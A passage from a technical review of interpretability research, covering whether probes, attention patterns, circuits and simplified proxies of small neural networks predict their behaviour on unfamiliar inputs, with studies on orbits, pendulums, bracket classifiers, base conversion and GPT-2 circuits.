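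Teaching the models the force itself did not help. Models trained this way had a mean error of 4.88, compared with 1.08 for ordinary training, although the results varied so much between seeds that this is weak evidence of harm. Teaching angular momentum did not make the models reliably more robust either. When Christou and colleagues supplied masses and velocities as inputs, this extra task lowered the average error in only three of twelve test conditions.

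Changing the number of planets increased forecast error much more than modest changes in mass did. For a model that predicted the planet's movement relative to its star, error rose from 0.26 to 0.44 with higher masses and fell to 0.10 with lower ones. The researchers then added a second planet that exerted no force on the first, so the first planet's true orbit was unchanged. The model's error on the first planet rose from 0.66 to 5.04, about the same as if it had assumed that the planet would stand still. The training sequences had alternated between star and planet, so the new format may have contributed as much to the error as any gap in the model's physics. Running the model separately on each planet and its star preserved the original forecasts exactly. That fix relies on knowing that the planets do not interact, and an engineer could devise it without looking inside the network.

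Christou and colleagues fitted linear probes to four frozen models to read out acceleration, and no probe explained more than about 1% of its size. One model had less than a third of another's forecasting error, but acceleration was no easier to read from it.

A pendulum experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether a law of motion helps under changed conditions. The researchers gave a model a learned equation of motion, which it used to predict the pendulum's motion from an initial state estimated from two images. Under familiar conditions, its error in the angle was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a model that predicted image features directly. This advantage disappeared with a pendulum 1.5 times as long, for which the errors were 0.99 and 0.90 radians respectively.

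The equation became useful again when the researchers let its constant change. For a range of altered pendulums, they kept the network's weights fixed and fitted one number, the ratio of gravity to length, to 32 observed frames. This cut the error from 0.72 to 0.001 radians when the frames gave the true angles and velocities, but only from 0.75 to 0.62 when the model had to estimate them from images. A law of motion can therefore make forecasts far more robust, provided its constants can be re-estimated and the measurements are good. However, the designers supplied the form of this equation rather than discovering it inside a trained network.

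### Represented but not used

The evidence for Keplerian and Newtonian models rests on probes, but a network may not use the information a probe can read from it. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) examined this problem for conserved quantities such as energy. The parameters of an orbit's ellipse are also conserved. For a planet much lighter than its star, the energy per unit of mass is $-GM/2a$, where $a$ is half the length of the ellipse, so a probe that reads $a$ is in effect reading the energy.

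Their test is activation patching along a single direction $\hat u$, the one that a linear probe uses to read the quantity. In the activations $h(s)$ for one state, they replace only the component along $\hat u$ with the component from another state $s'$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h(s) + \hat u\,\big(\hat u \cdot h(s') - \hat u \cdot h(s)\big).$$

The researchers run the rest of the network for one step and calculate the correlation $\tau$ between the change in the output and the difference in the conserved quantity between the two states. $\tau$ is near 1 if the output follows the replaced quantity and near 0 if it does not. As a control, they replace the component along a random direction.

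The researchers ran the test on small networks trained to predict the next state. For comparison, they added a new output and trained it to report the conserved quantity or something equivalent to it, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

| System and quantity | Probe $R^2$ | $\tau$ for next-state prediction | $\tau$ for the new output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
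| Orbit, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Orbit, angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The next-state predictions did not follow the conserved quantity even when a probe could read it almost perfectly, which makes sense because the current position and velocity already determine the next state. The same was true of kinetic energy in a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters. The last column is less informative because an output trained to report energy must depend on wherever the network encodes it.

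As with ablation, replacing a quantity that the network uses can have no effect if the network holds redundant copies of it. On the pendulum, Liao and Cao replaced up to 16 dimensions and found no effect, but they do not report the same check for orbits. Their orbit networks also received velocities directly, whereas the Keplerian model had to work from positions. The Keplerian model's forecasts may therefore depend on its ellipse parameters. Liu and colleagues did not test this by replacing those parameters, and they did not replace the force in the Newtonian model either.

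Liao and Cao do connect this distinction to unfamiliar inputs, but they use an artificial task with a misleading shortcut rather than orbits. Probes read the relevant quantity perfectly in all twelve of their models. Six models relied on the shortcut and got 14% of the unfamiliar inputs right, while the other six got all of them right. The difference between the two values of $\tau$ averaged −0.13 in the models that relied on the shortcut and 0.66 in the others, and its correlation with accuracy across the twelve models was 0.97. Because the models fall into two distinct groups, the correlation mainly shows that the test distinguishes them. The test did, however, detect the reliance on the shortcut, which the probes had missed.

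### Interpreting the model or the world

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, use the orbit study to argue that interpretability is a poor route to scientific discovery because it explains the model, not the world. If the network did not learn Newton's law in training, they say, no analysis will extract the law from it. They point to a similar problem in models of gene activity, whose circuits reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. They conclude that training itself must encourage a network to organise its knowledge around mechanisms.

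They also cite protein models in which researchers have found features that correspond to binding sites and other known structures, so a model trained only to predict sometimes learns real features of the world. But biologists already knew these concepts, and recognising a familiar concept is easier than discovering a new one. Liu and colleagues likewise had to know about force and ellipses before they could train probes for them.

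The objection matters less when the aim is robustness, because a model's forecasting errors depend on what it computes, whether or not that matches the world. An engineer who learns that a model has effectively memorised the mass of one star knows not to use it for another. For the same reason, finding the correct law inside a network does not make it safe to use elsewhere. The pendulum model had a suitable equation of motion but still failed when the pendulum's length changed, until the researchers adjusted the constant.

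## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from internal structure

A probe could read a pendulum's energy from a network whose forecasts did not depend on that energy. Editing a network requires knowing which quantities it uses, but predicting its behaviour may not, because an internal pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) made this argument using small bracket classifiers, and Li and colleagues developed it with their 270 classifiers.

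### Two rules that fit the training data

Each classifier labels a string of round brackets True or False. Two rules fit its training labels. The equal-count rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket.

The difference is easiest to see in terms of depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. If $d_j$ is the depth at the $j$-th of $n$ brackets, the equal-count rule requires $d_n = 0$. The nesting rule requires $d_n = 0$ and also $d_j \ge 0$ for every $j$. The string "())(()" has these depths:

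| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The equal-count rule accepts the string because the final depth is zero, but the nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket is a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket before it. The shortest string on which the rules disagree is ")(".

Half of the training strings satisfied both the nesting rule and the equal-count rule, and half satisfied neither, so a model could get every label right with either rule. Li and colleagues trained models with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, running each of the 18 combinations 15 times with different initial weights and data orders. They tested the models on 1,000 strings that have equal counts but break the nesting rule. Rejecting these strings counted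 as correct, so a model that perfectly follows the nesting rule has an out-of-distribution accuracy of 100%, and one that perfectly follows the equal-count rule has 0%.

Sixty-six models accepted all 1,000 strings, and 61 of these had a single layer. Another 28 models rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three rejected them all, so most "nesting" models follow the rule only approximately. Three-layer models varied the most. In the most extreme cases, changing only the initial weights or only the data order shifted OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

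### Heads that track depth

The models give their answer at a final end-of-string token, so Li and colleagues examined where each head attends from that token. A head tracks depth on a string if one attention threshold separates the brackets of negative depth from all the others. In "())(()", such a head gives the third bracket either more attention than any other bracket or less. A depth-tracking head does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of bracket. (The researchers have also called these heads "hierarchical".)

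Almost all depth-tracking heads are of two types. A negative-depth head consistently attends more to brackets of negative depth. A sign-matching head does so only when the last bracket also has negative depth. Otherwise, it attends more to the other brackets. The last bracket in "())(()" has depth zero, so a sign-matching head attends to every bracket except the third. Among models with depth-tracking heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the negative-depth type and 8% had both.

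No model had a depth-tracking head in its first layer, because the architecture rules one out. Attention in the first layer depends only on each token's identity and position. A closing bracket in third place is represented identically there in "())" and "(()", although its depth is −1 in the first string and 1 in the second. A head can attend to brackets by depth only if an earlier layer has computed their depth. A depth-tracking head is therefore a sign that the network has computed the depth of individual brackets, which the nesting rule requires. One-layer models cannot have such heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

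### How well the heads predict the rule

About 96% of the models with a depth-tracking head on familiar strings followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones, but only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. The absence of such a head is weaker evidence because a model can apply the rule with uniform attention, as Wen and colleagues showed for brackets of several types.

Two layers are enough to check the nesting of a single type of bracket. The first layer counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, and at each position it averages the values so far. In "())(()", these averages are 1, 0, −1/3, 0, 1/5 and 0. An MLP can flag the negative average, and the second layer can then average the flags over the string. Any result above zero means the string breaks the nesting rule. No head in this model would attend to one bracket more than another.

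The number of layers and the strength of weight decay also help to predict which rule a model learns. Li and colleagues therefore compared three predictors on models not used for fitting. The first was whether the model had a depth-tracking head. The second combined attention statistics on familiar strings that do not involve depth, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the positions. The third used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. The score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.

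| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models trained with familiar settings, the settings predict the rule a model follows more accurately than its internals do, and they take no extra work to obtain. The settings do well partly because a third of the models have one layer and never follow the nesting rule. For an unseen combination of layer count and weight decay, the settings are almost useless, but the attention patterns keep much of their predictive value.

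Comparing models trained with the same settings separates the two influences more directly. Li and colleagues grouped the models by number of layers and weight decay. In every group of two- or three-layer models that varied widely in OOD accuracy, at least three quarters of the models with a depth-tracking head matched or beat the median model without one. The association therefore does not come only from layers and weight decay. The number of heads per layer had no significant effect on OOD accuracy, so it cannot explain the association either.

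A developer who has trained the same model with 15 different seeds could use this finding to choose among the resulting models. But anyone who knows both rules could instead give each model a dozen strings such as ")(" and see what it does. The study does not compare the two methods, but the behavioural test would almost certainly work better. Internal evidence would be more useful where nobody can produce the unfamiliar inputs, but then it would also be harder to establish which internal pattern to look for.

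### Flattening the attention

To test whether the models rely on their attention patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. OOD accuracy fell in models with negative-depth heads, as expected if those heads find the brackets that break the rule, but rose in models with sign-matching heads. The attention patterns of sign-matching heads therefore made the models worse at following the nesting rule, even though these heads were just as strongly associated with it as negative-depth heads. They found the same contrast when they replaced each attention pattern with its average and, with smaller effects, when they forced equal attention in one head at a time.

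The contrast depends on how one classifies the heads. In this analysis, Li and colleagues classified them by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, which can differ from their behaviour on familiar ones. About 23% of the heads that tracked depth on familiar strings no longer did so reliably on unfamiliar ones, and 25% of the sign-matching heads switched to attending to brackets of negative depth. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening either type tended to lower OOD accuracy.

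This weakens the study's most surprising claim, that a pattern can predict a rule while suppressing it. A forecast has to rely on how heads behave on familiar strings. Models with either type of head, classified by that behaviour, tended to get worse when their attention was flattened. The clear cases of suppression come from heads that the researchers could identify only once they had the unfamiliar strings.

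Flattening the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so anyone who ran the ablation only on those strings would have concluded that the patterns hardly mattered. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. Counting could be one such backup, because it needs only uniform attention. A nesting model that fell back on counting would lose no accuracy on familiar strings but would accept every string in the OOD test.

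### A rule left over from early training

On unfamiliar strings, some one-layer models followed neither of the two rules that fit the training data. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. The table compares this first-symbol rule with the other two. Its first two strings are of a kind seen in training, and its last two are unfamiliar.

| String | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
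|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | True |
|) | False | False | True |
|)(() | True | False | True |
| )( | True | False | False |

On familiar strings, the first-symbol rule accepts every valid string but rejects only half of the invalid ones, which gives an accuracy of 75%. The models that followed this rule on unfamiliar strings scored at least 99% on familiar ones, so they must have used a better rule there.

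Li and colleagues think the first-symbol rule comes from a circuit that was useful early in training and that the model later learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. In support of this, one-layer models that ended up counting often went through a stage with about 55% OOD accuracy, which is what the first-symbol rule produces. Saved copies from that stage did judge strings by their first symbol. The rule survived to the end of training only in models without weight decay, which tends to remove circuits that a network no longer needs. However, the researchers inferred the circuit from the models' behaviour and did not locate it in the weights.

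Looking for depth-tracking heads would not reveal this problem, because neither the counting models nor the first-symbol models have them. Someone who knew only the two intended rules would see no such heads in a one-layer model and predict that it would accept ")(", but a first-symbol model rejects that string.

### Prediction without a cause

Li and colleagues call their approach instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that theories should predict observations and need not describe hidden realities. They compare it to genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair with painkiller tolerance. On this view, a depth-tracking head is useful if it predicts the nesting rule, even if the network doesn't use the head to apply that rule.

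Such a trace could be predictive because a head can attend by depth only if an earlier layer has computed depth, and some other component may use the same information to apply the nesting rule. The head would then show that the necessary information exists, even if its own output were useless or mildly harmful. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that sign-matching heads might be side effects of learning the nesting rule, though they also consider that these heads may malfunction on unfamiliar inputs.

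But this kind of prediction requires many comparable models. The 96% figure applies to models that share an architecture and a training set, and the researchers could calculate it only because they had tested those models on unfamiliar strings. Someone with a single network could guess that a depth-tracking head implies the nesting rule, but would not know how often that guess is right. The association also weakened in models that differed from these only in number of layers and weight decay, and a different training set could weaken it further.

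Predicting behaviour from internal structure also requires a list of possible rules. The researchers designed the data around two rules, knew that depth distinguished them, and looked for attention patterns related to depth. Even in this simple task, they found the first-symbol rule only by examining how the models behaved on unfamiliar strings.

Causal evidence may be more useful in other settings. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that features with a distinctive causal role in a language model were the most robust predictors of whether its answer was correct.

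### Extensions to sentences and images

Li and colleagues later repeated their analysis on 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters. Again, two rules fit the training data. One moves the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "does") to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while the main-clause rule produces the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

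The researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. These models were more likely to follow the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and ranking held-out models by whether they had such a head gave a score of 0.76. The models differed essentially only in their seeds, so differences in training settings could not have produced this result. Flattening the heads changed average accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. The attention pattern predicts whether a model follows the main-clause rule, but there is no sign that the pattern supports or suppresses that rule.

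A weakness of this test is that the main auxiliary in every familiar sentence is also the first, so a head that looks for the first auxiliary would pass too. This may partly explain why some models with such a head did not follow the main-clause rule. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a similar ambiguity in translation. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the data can't show whether a neuron responds to doctors or to men. They argue that an interpretation should also hold outside the training distribution before anyone uses it to judge a model.

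Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tried to predict the accuracy of 48 image classifiers on an unfamiliar style of picture. Their main dataset has seven classes of object in four styles, namely photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The classifiers train on three styles and face the fourth as a test. For each class and training style, the researchers extract a circuit, represent it as a graph and measure its similarity to the others. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another, and there are $c$ classes, the score is

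$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij}.$$

A model scores well if, for example, its circuit for dogs in photographs resembles its circuit for dogs in paintings but not its circuit for horses. This score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unfamiliar style, compared with 0.73 for validation accuracy on the training styles, so the circuits seem to add information. The practical gain was smaller. When the unfamiliar style was cartoons, a developer would have had to test the top five models by circuit score to find the best one, or the top seven by validation accuracy.

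The method needs several training styles, though not a known list of rules. With only one style, the correlation fell to roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The method also compares models instead of predicting which pictures a given model will misclassify. The 48 models each had a different combination of architecture, training method and regularisation, and Banerjee and colleagues do not compare their score with a predictor based on those settings. In the bracket study, such a predictor beat the internal evidence. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of styles grows, but they assume that models with higher OOD accuracy also have higher circuit scores, which is the relationship in question.

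### Finding failures by reading a network

Researchers can predict specific failures of a network from a sufficiently detailed account of it, without studying a population of models. In an early informal experiment, a hobbyist trained small transformers without MLP layers on 24-letter strings, each made of a random six-letter block repeated four times.

The hobbyist first looked at the direct path from the embedding to the output, which bypasses the attention heads. On this path, every letter lowered the probability that the same letter would come next. This is reasonable for random text, where a letter follows itself only one time in 26, but it should make predictions worse on blocks of doubled letters such as AABBCC. The loss on such strings did rise, from 1.24 to 2.31 in a one-layer model and from 1.40 to 2.31 in a two-layer model. Only about one random block in 17,576 consists of three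 doubled letters, so an ordinary test set would probably not reveal the problem.

The attention patterns suggested that the one-layer model copied from the most recent occurrence of the block and the two-layer model from the earliest. This makes no difference when all the blocks are the same, but it led to another prediction for strings whose blocks differ. If a string begins with XYZRST followed by ABCDEF, the one-layer model should go on to repeat ABCDEF, and the two-layer model should repeat XYZRST.

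| Model | Loss if XYZRST repeats | Loss if ABCDEF repeats |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Two layers | 0.73 | 6.42 |

A lower loss means the model gave that continuation a higher probability, so both predictions were correct, although the difference was small for the one-layer model. The two models had performed similarly on ordinary strings.

These predictions are more specific than those from the bracket study because they describe what a particular network will do with particular inputs. The same is true of the Pizza formula for modular addition. The ablation test for sorting models is in between, because the researchers needed many models to link its result to failures on longer lists.

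Reading a circuit in this way is much harder in a large network, but it has worked at least once. In an example Li and colleagues mention, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) inspected a language model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way it could fail, and confirmed their account by constructing a "visual illusion" for the model. General-purpose tools have been less successful. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that AI agents with tools for reading a language model's activations predicted the effects of changes to a prompt no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

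## Explanations that fit the training inputs and fail on others

Even a small transformer has thousands of weights, so researchers rarely explain the whole computation. They plot activations along two or three directions, sort them into clusters, or treat an attention head as attending to a single token. Their explanation then describes a simplified version of the network, which they normally compare with the original on familiar inputs. For robustness, the simplified version also has to match the original on unfamiliar inputs.

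### How a proxy depends on its data

A common way to simplify an attention head is singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of principal component analysis. A researcher runs the network on a sample of inputs, collects the head's queries and keys, and keeps only the few directions along which these vectors are largest. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, the proxy uses $Pq$ and $Pk$ in place of the query $q$ and the key $k$. The error in each attention score is

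$$q\cdot k-(Pq)\cdot(Pk)=q^{\top}(I-P)\,k,$$

which involves only the discarded directions. Suppose the query and the key each extend 0.1 along one discarded direction on the sampled inputs, giving an error of 0.01. If they each extend 2 along it on an unfamiliar input, the error is 4, which may well change where the head attends. The sample would give no warning of this.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured this problem by building runnable proxies for models and comparing them with the originals. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on 200,000 valid strings containing 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The transformers then had to choose the right closing bracket when its partner was at least 10 positions back. They were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening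 and closing brackets had appeared in training, nearly perfect on unseen patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

Low-dimensional plots suggested that the first layer computes the depth at each position and the second uses it to find the most recent unmatched bracket. To see how much the plots left out, the researchers simplified the second layer's queries and keys in two ways, using either SVD or k-means clustering, which groups vectors and replaces each one with the centre of its group. Both methods were fitted to 1,000 training sequences.

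With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the SVD proxy made almost exactly the same predictions as the original model on familiar patterns. On unseen patterns its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still nearly all correct. Proxies made by clustering showed a similar gap. The proxies preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but represented its exact depth less precisely, so they often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. On deeper strings, even a proxy with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases that the original handled correctly, so someone studying these proxies would underestimate how well the original generalizes.

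However, the result on unseen patterns is only partly about unfamiliar inputs. There are about 9.7 million valid patterns of 30 brackets, so almost every new string drawn from the training distribution has an unseen pattern. Results on a sample of these new strings were nearly identical to those for long strings with unseen patterns. The "familiar" test set was unrepresentative because it contained only short strings. Length can't explain the whole gap, since the gap also appeared on unseen patterns of at most 32 brackets. But the proxies were already unreliable on ordinary held-out strings, and a more representative test set would have shown this. The deeper strings are a clearer case of distribution shift.

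### A proxy that does better than the network

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that needs no sample of inputs. In the second layer, the models put almost all their attention on one bracket, so the researchers replaced this with one-hot attention, which puts all of it on the highest-scoring bracket. This proxy matched the original on every test set except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but spread too much attention over the others, which one-hot attention prevents.

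The SVD proxy fails on some inputs that the model handles correctly, so an engineer who relied on it might reject a usable model. Relying on the one-hot proxy is usually more dangerous, because it correctly answers some deep strings that the model gets wrong. The one-hot proxy is also a small edit that improved the model outside its training distribution, though Friedman and colleagues used it to test an explanation, not to repair the model.

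In the second experiment, the researchers trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character of Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They then used SVD to simplify one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. Deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

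The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names already used in the function than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Proxies may be least reliable where a network has to match something exactly, as it does in most of the algorithmic tasks researchers choose for small models.

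Adding unfamiliar inputs to the sample might narrow these gaps, but only if such inputs are already available. Even then, SVD could discard an important feature with little variance. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Explaining a whole circuit involves simplifying many components, and the errors could add up.

### Values that are present but not passed on

A proxy can leave out something the network uses, and a probe can suggest a step the network doesn't use. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested for the second mistake on a task whose intermediate steps are easy to write down. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, the network must report one digit of $N$ written in base $B$:

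$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^{D}}\right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

In base 6, for example, 200 is 532, because 200 = 5 × 36 + 3 × 6 + 2. To find the digit at position 1, one computes $6^1 = 6$, divides 200 by that to get about 33.3, rounds down to 33 and takes the remainder after division by 6, which is 3.

Three ten-layer transformers learned this for numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30, averaging 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of numbers and bases seen in training. Linear probes seemed to confirm that the networks follow the formula. At the token for $D$, the probes recovered $B^D$ perfectly and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A linear fit using only the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached an $R^2$ of just 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient. But probes could also recover the intermediate values from untrained networks, in some cases almost as well, so finding these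 values in the trained networks was weak evidence that the networks had learned to compute them for the task.

Darade and Thorat next blocked attention from the output positions to the token for $D$, one group of layers at a time. The quotient was easiest to read at layer 2 (counting from 0). Yet accuracy was still 99.75% when they blocked layers 4 to 9 and 91% when they blocked layers 2 to 9. It fell to 35% when they blocked layer 1 as well. The outputs depended mostly on information taken from this token in the early layers.

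The researchers used activation patching to find out what information the output positions used. They took the keys and values for the $D$ token from a donor prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs and supplied them to the output positions at every layer. If the output positions used the quotient, changing any of the inputs should have affected the answer.

| Donor prompt differs in | Answer still fits the original prompt | Answer fits the donor prompt |
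|---|---|---|
| Number $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| Base $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| Position $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The outputs used only the requested position from this token, although the quotient could also be read from it. A search for a smaller circuit supported this finding. The resulting circuit kept about a fifth of the possible attention connections, had 93.4% accuracy, and carried $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the output along mostly separate routes.

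This is stronger evidence than the earlier result on conserved quantities, because the probed values here are steps in an obvious solution, whereas that network could predict the next state without computing energy. Darade and Thorat still keep their claim narrow. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the network may calculate a quotient there. They also did not test unfamiliar bases. The formula works equally well in base 30 and base 31, so anyone who trusted the probes would expect the network to work in both. The patching results remove much of the reason to expect this, but they do not show that the network would fail.

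### Many explanations for one network

Causal tests rule out some explanations but may leave many others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a tiny network pass the standard tests. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It is small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit.

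They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and tested whether each matched the network. Algorithms for XOR can use different intermediate values. For instance, one can compute "either input but not both", and another "the first without the second, or the second without the first". An algorithm passes if swapping its intermediate values between inputs always changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches to different parts of the network.

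As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so testing on a single easy task may exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were only three neurons wide.

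They consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. For prediction, this reply holds wherever the competing explanations agree. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network in which two circuits, one a single component and the other a pair of different components, each reproduce the output on every possible input. The reply is weaker when circuits have matched only on familiar inputs, because they may disagree on others, and then they can't all be right about the network. Researchers need a test that distinguishes them, such as the change of activation function that favoured the coset explanation over the matrix multiplication one.

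### Scores that depend on how one measures

Researchers often rank circuits by a faithfulness score, which measures how much of a behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave the keys to" with the other person's name. The score is the right name's lead over the wrong one with only the circuit intact, as a percentage of that lead in the full model.

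The paper that introduced the circuit reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues recalculated the score while varying whether they ablated whole components or the connections between them, what value they substituted, and whether they treated token positions separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages (90% and 500%) gives 295%. On single prompts, Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes these extreme scores to prompts on which the full network's own effect is small, and treats them as an artefact of the metric. This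 is a reasonable explanation of the outliers, but it less clearly explains the rest of the spread, since the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points.

Even when a model's program is known, whether a connection belongs to the correct circuit can depend on the ablation used. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a program instead of learned in training. One of them computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. Setting one of its connections to zero breaks the model, but replacing that connection's value with the one from another input changes nothing, because the connection supplies only position information, which is the same for every input. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit with the same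 kind of ablation that the methods used.

Swapping values between inputs can reveal only components whose output varies across those inputs. A component that gives the same output on every string of 20 tokens would be left out of the circuit, even if it behaved differently on strings of 200. Tests on familiar inputs can mislead for this reason, and also because of backup circuits, which may have hidden the effect of flattening attention in the bracket classifiers.

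Later work has not produced a single best measure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that no combination of method and metric recovers the full known circuit for the same GPT-2 task. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports the results of several ablation methods together, which at least shows where the results differ.

### Deciding whether two interpretations are equivalent

Comparing the explanations of two networks is difficult if a single network can have many valid explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The paper's algorithm, Congruity, estimates equivalence without needing an explicit description of either interpretation.

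1. It makes variants of each network by changing components outside the network's circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact.
2. It checks whether a network's internal representations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. Two sets of representations are close if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error.
3. It repeats the check in both directions over $n$ rounds and counts the number of times $s$ that the network's own variant is at least as close.

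The score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

Each round has two checks. If the networks are indistinguishable, the variant should win about half the checks, so $s/n$ is about 1 and the score is close to 1. If the variant wins every check, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, while the average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On completing sentences with a name, the average was 0.73 within one family of language models, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

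The method detects known differences well, but it defines equivalence only for a chosen set of inputs. Two models could be equivalent on brackets nested 10 deep and diverge at 11. For trained networks, the first step also requires a circuit, whose contents depend on the ablation method. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could interpret a small model in place of an equivalent large one. The small model would then also be a simplified proxy and would need checking on unfamiliar inputs for the same reasons. A natural test is whether Congruity can separate the 270 bracket classifiers, which agree on familiar strings and differ on others.

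### Making explanations cover more inputs

The most direct remedy is to test an explanation on shifted data, as Friedman and colleagues did. *Certified Circuits* (2026) extracted circuits from image classifiers on the standard ImageNet pictures, then on shifted versions of the same classes. It measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuits found with its certification method overlapped more than those found with standard methods, except on ImageNet-O, a set of anomalous images, where the overlap varied widely for both.

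*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a circuit may score lower on shifted data because the model finds the new inputs harder, not because it uses a different mechanism there. A low score may also mean the circuit was poor from the start. With one discovery method, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3 on the same kind of data used to find them.

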